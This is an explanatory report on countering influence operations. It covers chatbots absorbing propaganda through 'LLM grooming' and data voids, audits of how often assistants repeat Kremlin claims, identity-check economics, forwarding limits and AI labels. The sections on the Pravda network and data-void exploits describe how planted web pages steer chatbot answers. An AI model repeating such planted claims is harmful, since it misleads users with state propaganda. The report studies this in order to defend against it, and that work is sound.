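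A more useful finding for defenders is that coordinated accounts appeared mostly in small cascades and near the start. They retweeted after an average of 259 minutes, compared with 354 for other accounts. Cinelli and colleagues infer that coordination can help a post get started, but that ordinary users decide whether it spreads widely. A health agency might therefore do better to have a few dozen clinics share its post promptly than to generate thousands of versions of it.

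### Subjects with few good sources

Extra content should matter most where there is almost none. Researchers use the term "data void" for a search term or subject with little reliable material. If an operator has published one page and defenders have published none, the defenders' share in the model is zero. Their first page raises their share to 50% whatever the value of γ, and no later page can add as much.

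Data voids often open during breaking news. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people searching for the town's name found false claims blaming left-wing groups before officials had published much. Chatbots that search the web have the same weakness. A single planted page can be enough to shape an answer when no other page covers the topic, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) found that such pages surfaced in 31% of answers. A search page at least shows the user that all the results come from obscure blogs, whereas a chatbot may combine them into one confidently worded paragraph.

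*Datavoidant* (2022) reviews research from the early months of Covid-19, when disinformation filled voids that underrepresented communities encountered while looking for health information on social media. It describes a case for filling such voids before anyone exploits them. Filling them early is easier when the questions are predictable, as with a new vaccine or an election. An operator who makes up a name or an event also creates a void around it, which defenders cannot fill in advance because they have never heard of the name or event.

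### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow, is the largest known attempt to flood the sources that chatbots use. According to Meduza (2025), it republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources and does no original reporting. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, believes the network is aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) was the first to report the company's findings, in March 2025.

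The network's articles could reach a chatbot if developers collect them as training data, a tactic known as "LLM grooming", or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web to answer a question. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* puts the network's output in 2024 at 3.6 million articles spreading 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. Pulse-Z cites an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, that output rose from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000 in May 2025. NewsGuard's total averages nearly 10,000 a day for 2024, compared with ISD's 6,000, so these counts are rough.

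According to International Intrigue, Bloomberg obtained documents from a Kremlin-linked unit that described creating 200,000 German web pages designed to influence AI sources.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit found that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises the audit for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. For that paper, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The citations almost always appeared when the question was about a detail that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blame data voids rather than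 successful grooming.

NewsGuard defends its leading questions by arguing that some users do approach chatbots with an agenda. That is a fair reason to include such questions, but it does not establish how often ordinary users will see propaganda.

Later tests have not produced a single figure either. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on false claims in the news, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested six on state falsehoods. Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) summarises a test of five models by the think tank Demos, which used material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots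 Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes the largest test of false narratives, which collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

| Test | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, some famous and some obscure | 5% supported the claim |
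| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news, not only Russian ones | Over 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | About a quarter failed to debunk the story properly |
| Miller, September 2026 | Material from one Russian operation | 16.6% served the operation's aim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids that Kremlin-aligned sites had filled | About 70% repeated the claim |
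| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this spread. Greene and Shapiro found the lowest rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine, while GDI asked only about the hardest subjects. The tests also counted different things, with GDI including answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in about 20% of its answers and Mistral Large in about 34%, still high but far below 70%.

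Search engines are a useful comparison for chatbots because people would otherwise use them. In NPR's test, chatbots challenged false stories at least in part more often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the ordinary links.

### Which sources chatbots use

Even when chatbots cite hostile sources, the Pravda network accounts for few of the citations. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations. Most came from openly Russian state media and institutions, so the network had gained far less prominence from millions of copied articles than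 state broadcasters had from being well known.

These citations were also most common on well-documented subjects, which data voids cannot explain. But the answers were generally factual, so the Latvian study and the data-void research may concern different problems. A chatbot can cite Russian state media for a correct election date because those sites dominate what it finds in Russian. It is more likely to repeat a falsehood when nobody else has written about the subject. ISD found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine, but it asked its questions in five western European languages. Ridl reports that the choice among those languages made little difference.

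Over many years, the volume of content in a language may still affect what models learn. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A state that controls most of what people publish in a language supplies a much larger share of the training data than a network of copied websites easily could.

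Blocking the worst sites helps less than one might expect. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly, it cited the network's posts on the Russian platform VK instead. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim barely differed between the two conditions (10 and 13), though the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

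Reliable coverage can help even if it never mentions the false claim. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral answered yes some of the time, but in one of the better answers it said there was no evidence, noting that the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the front line, did not list Volnoye among recently captured settlements. A regular, complete record of the front line can cast doubt on many invented victories, so defenders do not need a separate article about each one.

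Fact-checks may have a similar long-term benefit. NPR reports research by Morgan Wack and others suggesting that models handle false claims much better once fact-checking articles are in their training data. This gives newsrooms a reason to publish a correction even after most human readers have lost interest.

### Covert messages from the defenders' side

Some Western operators have tried to counter hostile propaganda with fake accounts. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed overlapping networks that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described them in *Unheard Voice* (2022). The accounts used invented personas, some with computer-generated faces, and posed as independent news outlets. They criticised Russia, China and Iran, sometimes by sharing articles from US-funded broadcasters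 such as Voice of America. Meta later linked the network on its platforms to people associated with the US military.

The average tweet got 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. This is not a controlled comparison, because open accounts may have had more staff or a longer history. Still, it does not support the idea that Western messages need to hide their source to reach an audience.

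AI would have made the network's posts more fluent and far more numerous, but it could not have given the accounts a following. A covert network is also an influence operation even if every post is accurate. Platforms that judge accounts by conduct would have to remove it, so the defenders would be working against their own allies' detection teams.

No study has measured how public trust would change if a large, AI-written campaign of accurate messages were exposed. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, revealing a campaign chatbot's hidden instructions weakened its effect on attitudes, but labelling it as AI did not. If people react to public health messages in the same way, an agency loses little by admitting that AI helped to write them and risks much more by concealing its purpose.

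The damage could also extend to people who had nothing to do with the campaign. Suppose a health ministry created 5,000 fake accounts posing as parents to praise a vaccine. Once a journalist uncovered them, readers would have reason to doubt every real parent who said the same thing, and the vaccine's opponents could truthfully say that the ministry had faked support for it. The risk of exposure grows with time. If it is 5% a month, it is about 70% over two years.

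Open publication has its own weaknesses. People who distrust the government may ignore its website, and a newsroom needs time to establish what happened. But readers can take account of who is speaking, and a named publisher can correct a mistake in public. A newsroom can also build a record that editors, search engines and chatbots recognise, and a health body can name the experts behind its advice.

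AI is more useful to these publishers for adapting material than for producing more of it. In Latvia, for example, a reliable page in Russian would probably do more good than another hundred in Latvian. A health agency could check one statement carefully, then use AI to translate it into 20 languages and answer the questions people are searching for, publishing everything under its own name. A competent reader would still need to check each translation, but the agency would have to establish the facts only once.

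## Adding friction to accounts, advertising and sharing

Platforms add friction partly to make false identities expensive. An influence operation needs one for every account, while a health agency that publishes under its own name loses little when a platform checks its identity. In the cost formula, checks on new accounts raise a, the price of an account. Advertising rules make it harder to buy views, and limits on sharing reduce v, the number of real people who see each post. Labels leave the post up but show readers where an account or image came from.

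### Phone checks

A phone check takes an honest user a few seconds and requires giving up some privacy. An operator can pass one for a few cents on most platforms, but platforms can raise that cost without any new law. The Jerusalem Post reports that a US number costs about $3 to use on WhatsApp and 8 cents on X, although the vendor needs the same kind of SIM card for both. If an account lasts 20 posts, each model-written post costs 15 cents at the WhatsApp price and half a cent at the X price. Roozenbeek thinks stricter vetting may explain the higher price, and WhatsApp says it also screens users with technical and behavioural signals. Demand for local numbers probably also contributes, since other WhatsApp users can see them.

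Making phone numbers more expensive does not necessarily make accounts more expensive, because one number can support several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculate how much operators save this way:

Cost of g accounts = K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c

K is the price of a SIM card, m is the number of accounts each card supports, and c is the operator's other expense for each account, such as the price of an email address. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole card. In one example, based on prices for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014, K is $0.42, m is 5 and c is about half a cent. Sixty accounts need 12 cards and cost $5.38. Buying a separate verification code for each account instead, at $0.14 each, would bring the total to $8.74. The table shows how four changes would affect this operator and a person who buys one code to open one account.

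| Change | Extra cost for 60 accounts | Extra cost for one account |
|---|---|---|
| Codes cost one cent more | none | $0.01 |
| SIM cards cost one cent more | $0.12 | none |
| Every account costs one cent more | $0.60 | $0.01 |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | none |

The cap on accounts per phone number hurts the operator most and doesn't affect a person with one account. It would, however, restrict families who share a phone and people who keep separate work and private accounts on one number. Google says it has such a cap but doesn't publish the limit. The table also overstates what higher code prices would cost most honest users, since they already own a phone.

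CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop bots, raise c, the part of an account's cost that an operator cannot spread over several accounts. But services relay the puzzles to low-paid workers, who solve them for $1 to $4 per thousand, according to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026). A puzzle therefore adds at most 0.4 cents to the price of an account.

Google's experience a decade ago suggests that platforms can still influence the market. The price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30–40% while sellers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers. It recovered after Google penalised registrations from the providers that sellers abused most. Maleki and colleagues, who describe this episode, caution that the timing does not prove the cause.

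### SIM farms and national laws

Governments can also restrict the hardware, as the UK did with a ban on SIM farms that took effect in autumn 2026. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) describes these as devices that can use five or more SIM cards, at once or in rotation, to send texts or make calls in bulk. The Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business* says that supplying or possessing one without a good reason or adequate checks on the customer is an offence, punishable by an unlimited fine in England and Wales. Some businesses use SIM farms legitimately and must now be able to explain why. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives them and the police guidance on which uses are lawful.

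It is too early to say whether the ban has affected influence operations. Shortly before it took effect, information from the network operator VodafoneThree helped police make eight arrests and recover more than a million stolen card details, but that was a fraud case. The Cambridge researchers suggest using their price index to track the ban's effect. If the ban works, the price of a British verification should rise from roughly ten cents in 2024–25, unless vendors keep their British SIM cards in another country.

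In an operation in Latvia in October 2025, police seized 1,200 devices containing 40,000 active SIM cards from a service that supplied phone numbers to people in more than 80 countries, CyberScoop reports. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* links the service to 49 million accounts. If all of them had used the seized cards, each card would have supported about 1,225 accounts. The true figure is probably lower, because the network had likely used and discarded other cards. Still, Dek says one card can serve hundreds of platforms, so even a $10 card could add only a few cents to the price of each account.

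Russia has gone further than the UK by banning people from registering accounts for others. After the ban, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, but vendors in Russia kept selling verifications with numbers from other countries. The law therefore made it harder to pose as a Russian on WhatsApp or Telegram, where numbers are visible, but did little to stop Russian vendors from supplying fake American or German accounts.

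Russia also limits each citizen to 20 SIM cards and each immigrant to ten. heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp* reports that 89,000 citizens and 37,000 immigrants were over the limit, and that operators cut off more than seven million connections in early November 2025. About 6.5 million of these belonged to citizens, or roughly 73 for each citizen over the limit. Few people need that many, so a cap at this level can affect bulk buyers without affecting almost anyone else. A vendor can respond by recruiting more people to register cards in their own names, but this is slower and creates more witnesses.

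### Why identity checks can endanger users

The strict checks that hinder SIM farms can also expose dissidents, and they give the state a way to intervene, whatever the platform intended. Russian mobile operators, for example, have reportedly blocked the codes that people need to register on Telegram and WhatsApp. Truță (2025), in *Russia Blocks WhatsApp and Telegram Registrations*, explains that this keeps new users out without the government having to ban either app. It can also lock out existing users who change their number.

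Linking accounts to legal identities also puts users' privacy at risk. The EU asylum agency's *State control over the internet and digital platforms* cites a human rights lawyer who said that Russian police have access to the social networks run by Russian companies, including VK and the messenger MAX. The lawyer added that prosecutors have used private emails as evidence in numerous criminal cases. If a foreign platform kept a copy of every user's passport, a hacker or a court order could expose people who had never broken its rules.

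From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the real identity of anyone who posted. The communications regulator found that malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% of posts in the first year. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. This case concerns abusive comments rather than fake accounts, but the rule put every poster's personal data at risk for a small reduction in abuse.

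Many people would also be unable to comply. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others, such as refugees with passports from the government they fled, have documents they can't safely use.

### Proof that an account belongs to one person

A platform does not need a user's name to limit how many accounts that user opens. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way to prove that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. One version works as follows:

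1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a platform, the phone combines the secret with the platform's name to produce a code. It proves mathematically that a signed secret lies behind the code, without revealing the secret.
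4. The platform rejects a second account with the same code.

The same secret produces one code for X and a different one for Facebook, so the two companies cannot match a person's accounts, and the issuer cannot tell which platforms the person has joined. On each platform, m falls to one account per credential.

People can still sell their credentials. In 2023 CoinDesk reported that World IDs were selling for as little as $30 on a black market in China. The company that issued them, then called Worldcoin, did so after scanning a person's iris. Even a $30 credential can make automated posting expensive. If an account costs $30 and lasts 20 posts, each post costs $1.50, about three times as much as the human-written post in the earlier example. But a buyer can use the same credential on ten platforms, which lowers the cost to $3 per account, or 15 cents per post. The privacy protection makes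 this hard to detect, because each platform's records show only one new person with one account.

Weak checks would make verified accounts easier to resell. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a test of age checks on adult websites in Europe, warns that email and text-message checks could let resellers create reusable verified accounts or proofs at low cost. A platform can make resale harder by asking for fresh proof that a human is present, and *ThermoCAPTCHA* calls for tying that proof to the device that completed the check. Tying it to the device would prevent an operator from simply relaying a puzzle to a distant worker, but would not stop a real person from opening an account and handing it to an AI program.

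Even when a credential keeps a person's identity private from the platform, a government that controls credentials can refuse one to a critic, and a person without documents may not qualify. Having several independent issuers would reduce both risks, but someone could then open several accounts by getting a credential from each. Researchers have also proposed "pseudonym parties", where everyone in an area gathers at the same time and each person receives one credential. Participants don't need a passport, but they have to attend in person, which may be hard for someone who is ill and dangerous for someone in hiding.

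Until these designs have been shown to work in practice, a platform could ask for stronger proof only when an account behaves suspiciously or its user requests something valuable, such as the ability to run political advertisements. Someone who follows 30 people and never posts wouldn't need to provide it, because such an account is of almost no use to an influence operation.

### Checks on paid reach

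Advertisers are a better target for identity checks than ordinary users because far fewer people buy advertisements, and those who do already provide payment details. In August 2026, Meta described nine networks separately from Doppelganger and its offshoots, and listed advertising by five of them. The follower counts in the table may include duplicates and fake accounts.

| Network | Spent on ads | Followers | Spent per follower |
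|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, posing as local groups in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | $27,600 | 64,600 | 43 cents |
| France and Spain, promoting Russian interests | $21,400 | 189,600 | 11 cents |
| Russia, International Burke Institute | $6,400 | about 400 | $16 |
| Russia, targeting Hungary's election | $1,400 | 15,200 | 9 cents |
| Israel, influence for hire | $100 | 280,500 | under a tenth of a cent |

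The four networks serving Russian interests spent all but $100 of the $56,900 total. Stricter advertising checks could therefore have hindered them without affecting the Israeli network, which relied on automated comments. Meta reported no spending for the other four networks, including the Iranian one with 79,400 Instagram followers. The Burke Institute gained few followers on Meta's platforms for its money, though it may have wanted readers instead.

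*Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026), a report for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, draws on interviews with people who had worked on advertising fraud at large platforms. It recommends verifying advertisers and checking their accounts so that fraud is "not worth the effort". These checks also delay every honest advertiser, and the platform loses business from those who give up. Platforms have a reason to hesitate, because fraudulent advertising brings in revenue. Gurley and Allen cite a Reuters report that Meta had projected that a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from it.

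That standard suits scammers better than influence operators. A scammer stops when getting past the checks costs more than the victims pay, but a state expects to lose money on propaganda and may keep going despite the cost.

Operators can also register accounts in someone else's name. Meta traced the French and Spanish network to freelancers, probably working for people in Russia, and some of its profiles seemed to come from account farms. A freelancer in Paris could pass an identity check with a genuine French document. The check would still give investigators a person to question, and operators would find that person harder to replace than a ten-cent account.

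Rules that apply only to political advertising create another gap, because the advertiser or the platform has to recognise an advertisement as political. The French and Spanish network built its following with non-political patriotic advertisements to avoid Meta's rules. Another Russian network bought favourable coverage of a Kremlin official on a site that publishes articles for money, then promoted the coverage with advertisements.

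*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), by Victor Le Pochat, Laura Edelson and colleagues, examined 33.8 million advertisements. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more of the political advertisements that advertisers had not declared than it detected, so most of them kept running. In the United States, 55% of the undeclared advertisements it flagged as political were not, so its enforcement also burdened honest businesses.

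The European Union's political advertising rules began to apply in October 2025. They require labels showing who paid and ban sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election. Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU. The Russian network that targeted Hungary's 2026 election ran some anyway by not declaring them as political, and spent about $1,400. Meta removed the network before the vote, but Hungarian parties that obeyed Meta's ban couldn't buy political advertising on Facebook to respond to it.

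### Slowing what real people share

Account friction grows with the number of accounts an operator runs, while sharing friction grows with the number of times people try to share. If each account costs an extra dollar, an operator with 1,000 accounts pays $1,000 more, even if nobody reads the posts. Publishing ten times as much from those accounts adds nothing to the bill. A limit on sharing barely hinders the operator directly, since software can press an extra button, but it affects the real people who spread the story. If 50,000 of them want to pass it on, the limit applies 50,000 times, whether one fake account started the story or a thousand did.

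The cascade model used earlier for removal shows where this matters. If each share leads to r more on average, one initial share produces 1/(1 − r) shares in total. The table shows the effect of a 10% cut in r.

| Further shares per share (r) | Total shares before | Total shares after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 5.26 | 47% |

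Sharing friction is therefore nearly useless against a network whose posts real people ignore, but it could work well against Storm-1516's invented stories. Most of the delay falls on honest users. A three-second prompt takes 833 hours of users' time for every million shares, and most of those shares have nothing to do with an influence operation.

#### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp is the largest example. It once let a user forward a message to up to 250 chats at a time. In 2018 it cut this to 20, or five in India, and in 2019 to five everywhere. WhatsApp later said that the limits reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. In April 2020 it added a stricter limit for "highly forwarded" messages, which had already passed through a chain of at least five people. Users could forward these to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp soon reported that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%.

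These are the company's own before-and-after figures, with no comparison group, and the second change came early in the Covid-19 pandemic. WhatsApp encrypts messages and cannot read them, so nobody could tell how many of the lost forwards were false. A family forwarding a hospital's real phone number faced the same limit as someone forwarding a fake cure. But the limits had the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide what was true.

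In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Philipe de Freitas Melo, Carolina Coimbra Vieira and colleagues modelled how messages spread through public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that forwarding limits could delay a message considerably but not stop a highly contagious one. This is partly because a single forward to a group can reach hundreds of members, and because users can copy the text into a new message, which removes its forwarding history. Delay is still useful if fact-checkers or officials use the extra hours.

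#### Prompts to read or think

In 2020, Twitter began asking people who had not opened an article whether they wanted to read it before sharing it. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, but it did not show that they shared fewer false articles. A reading prompt also does not help when the claim is in a video, or when the post links to a genuine article, as the Chinese posts about data centres did.

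Accuracy prompts are based on the idea that people care about truth but get distracted. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the usual test, in which participants judge the accuracy of an unrelated headline before deciding what to share. In 2022, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 such experiments, with 26,863 participants in total, and found that the prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10%.

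The effect was smaller on real platforms. Hause Lin and colleagues reported two large trials in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024). On Facebook, they randomly assigned about 33 million users to see an accuracy reminder or not. Among users who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder reduced the proportion who did so again in the next hour by 2.6%. On Twitter, three reminders a day for more than a week reduced the corresponding proportion by 3.7% to 6.3%.

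If a 2.6% reduction carried over to every share, it would cut the total spread of a story with r at 0.9 by about 19%. That assumption is optimistic because the Facebook result covered only one hour and only people with a history of sharing misinformation. The prompts are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the true effect is much smaller. But a person who believes a forged document may think hard about its accuracy and share it anyway. Nudges also may not change where people get their information. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes a field experiment in which they did not change whom followers of misinformation chose to follow.

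#### Limits on fast-spreading posts

Twitter made a blunter change in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. People who tried to repost something first saw a box inviting them to add a comment, though they could leave it blank. Twitter said total sharing fell by 20%, but many of the extra comments were one word long. The company removed the box in December.

Daniel Ershov and Juan Morales found in *Sharing News Left and Right* (2024) that news outlets lost shares and website visits after the change, and that left-leaning outlets lost more shares than right-leaning ones. A rule that looks neutral can therefore affect political groups differently if some users are more willing to share despite it.

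A narrower approach slows only the posts that are spreading fastest, giving someone time to check them. If 2% of those posts were false, the platform would delay 49 accurate posts for every false one, and many of the 49 would be breaking news. In October 2020, for example, Facebook temporarily reduced the spread of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop while waiting for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it.

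Slowing or removing shared material may change what people see without changing what they think. Andrew Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw less news from untrustworthy sources but also knew less about the news. The change did not reduce polarisation, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). The experiment did not target an influence operation, and a limit lasting a few hours would remove much less of the useful news.

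### Labels for country and AI content

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where an account is based. Within hours, users found that several popular accounts posting as American patriots appeared to operate from abroad. One, MAGANationX, had nearly 400,000 followers and was labelled as based in Eastern Europe. The labels reduced honest users' privacy somewhat and were sometimes wrong. X warned that travel and VPNs could affect them. After finding errors for older accounts, it also removed information about where accounts had been created.

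The Cambridge researchers recommend location labels but note that many vendors already sell ways around them. The Iranian network with 79,400 followers on Instagram used only American and Canadian connections, so a label based on those connections would have supported its cover story. A second Russian network registered accounts with phone numbers that matched where its invented people supposedly lived. X also lets users display a region instead of a country, which helps protect people in repressive states but also helps operators there hide their location.

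An accurate country label helps only if people check it. Editors published work by Ervin B. Hoskins, an invented American journalist, even though his profiles revealed his location. Country labels also don't show who is paying the account holder, so an American living in Berlin would look more suspicious than a freelancer in Ohio working for Moscow.

AI labels depend on a similar chain of disclosure. Some AI companies attach a signed record of a file's origin, and others hide a watermark in the pixels or sound. A platform then has to detect the record or watermark and label the file for users. Screenshots and ordinary file conversion can strip the signed record. Watermarks survive more editing, but someone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

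Platforms often fail to label AI-made content even when nobody is trying to evade them. In 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos across several platforms and found that only about 30% were labelled correctly. The same year, *The Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms with its signed record intact. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and its notice was in the description. Platforms have also labelled real material as AI-made. In 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label after photographers complained that it appeared on real pictures with minor edits.

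At a 30% detection rate, readers can infer very little from a missing label. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images in a feed are AI-made. The platform labels 60 of them, so 140 of the 940 unlabelled images are AI-made. The chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made falls only from 20% to about 15%. Readers may trust unlabelled images more than this small drop justifies, because earlier research found that putting warnings on some false headlines made unmarked ones seem more accurate.

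Labels can also make people doubt accurate content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people were less willing to believe and share headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Labelling could therefore reduce trust in newsrooms that disclose their use of AI without affecting operators who hide theirs.

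The EU now requires disclosure of deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio and video made or altered with AI. The security vendor Aiuniti dates the obligation to 2 August 2026. Companies with a business in Europe have reason to comply, but people who run influence operations already conceal who they are. The rule will affect them mainly if the AI tool or the platform adds a label they cannot remove.

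## Free speech, legal powers and who may act

Suppose a platform can remove 100 fake accounts run by an influence operation, but only by silencing five real people who hold the views it promotes. Experiments can estimate how many readers the fake accounts would have reached, but cannot show whether protecting those readers justifies silencing the five people, or who should have the power to decide. Disagreement over these questions has already changed who can respond to influence operations, especially in the United States.

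### The case for exposure

Sarah Rogers, the US State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, is one of the most prominent officials who prefer counter-speech. In a May 2026 talk, she rejected the accusation that people who oppose censorship must want bots and foreign propaganda to spread. Jewish Insider's *Public diplomacy head Sarah Rogers touts Trump admin’s balance of free speech* (2026) reports that she wants to give people tools to judge for themselves whether content is authentic and true, without "a centralized thumb on the scale, certainly not any government one". She later welcomed X's August announcement about suspected Chinese accounts as a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure as a preferred propaganda response".

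This view starts from the fact that officials and companies make mistakes and have interests of their own. In October 2025, for example, the US attorney general said the Justice Department had asked Meta to shut down "ICE Sighting-Chicagoland", a Facebook page about immigration agents. Meta complied, according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026). Rogers serves in the administration that made this request. The request illustrates her point about government power, but it also undercuts the administration's claim to have stopped using that power.

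Removal can also silence real people, because operations often promote opinions that many citizens already hold. People can reply to an unfair correction, but not on a platform that has removed their account. Exposure leaves the material available, so readers can learn who is behind it and still decide that it makes a good point.

American constitutional law draws a similar line for the government. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office delivered foreign "communist political propaganda" only if the addressee asked for it. In 1987, it upheld a law requiring disclosures on political films distributed for foreign governments. Neither ruling stops a private platform from removing an account.

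Rogers gave an example from the war in Iran. She said that accounts probably controlled by a foreign adversary, as well as Western journalists, had spread an outdated map of American military assets in the Middle East, which people used to excuse attacks on civilian areas in Gulf countries. A platform could remove the fake accounts, but the journalists were real, so the government's proper response was to say that the map was wrong.

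However, Rogers also accused "Western leftists" of eagerly spreading an adversary's propaganda. Officials can use exposure to discredit their critics, and anyone they wrongly link to a foreign campaign usually has nowhere to appeal.

### The case for removal

Supporters of removal reply that fake accounts deceive people about who is speaking and how many others agree. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) argues that most of what manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political discourse if it came from authentic users. The company can therefore remove a network without judging its opinions. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, still treats a campaign as coordinated inauthentic behaviour only when false identities are "central to the operation".

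On this view, removal is like throwing out duplicate ballots. An operator who loses 99 of 100 accounts can still express the same opinion once, like everyone else. Leaving all 100 online and publishing a report about them would help only the readers who saw the report.

The argument has limits. A dissident who posts under an invented name to hide from the police is not pretending to be many people, and a platform that treated every pseudonym as deception would remove people who need protection. Investigators also choose which networks to examine. If they looked only at networks on one side of politics, they could apply a neutral rule to each network and still produce a biased result.

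Facebook has also removed networks of real people. In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (2021), it extended network removals to tightly organised groups whose members repeatedly broke its content rules, starting with one linked to Querdenken, a German movement against Covid restrictions. The company's definition of this "coordinated social harm", quoted in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), refers to networks of "primarily authentic users". There may be good reasons to remove such a group, but the company has to judge what its members post, so the argument for removing fake accounts does not apply.

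Coordination is an even weaker reason to ban people. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) identified 178 coordinated accounts that had shared at least one of 12 misleading posts, with 237 shares in total. In a simulated takedown that used knowledge of which posts were misleading, removing nine accounts eliminated 18.6% of the shares, and removing 30 eliminated 37.1%. That leaves about 149 shares among the other 148 accounts, or almost exactly one each. Banning all 178 would therefore have punished most of them for sharing a single misleading post. If they were real activists, that would be a harsh penalty for content that a correction could address.

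### Whether exposure and removal are alternatives

Renée DiResta rejects the idea that exposure is a new alternative to removal. From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. Platforms decided which accounts to remove, and researchers then examined what those accounts had done and whether anyone had paid attention. DiResta points out that X's August announcement covered the removals but left out most of this analysis.

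Exposure and removal also depend on the same investigation. Someone has to connect an account to an operator before anyone can truthfully tell the public that it is fake, and a platform needs the same evidence to remove it. Once the platform has that evidence, leaving the account online mainly benefits the operator, unless investigators want to keep watching it.

This reply does not address Rogers's objection to government involvement. She alleges that the Election Integrity Partnership, a research consortium the observatory helped lead in 2020, was a front for official censorship. The State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC), which countered foreign propaganda, had sent the partnership tips, and Rogers says the centre wanted platforms to take down the content described in them.

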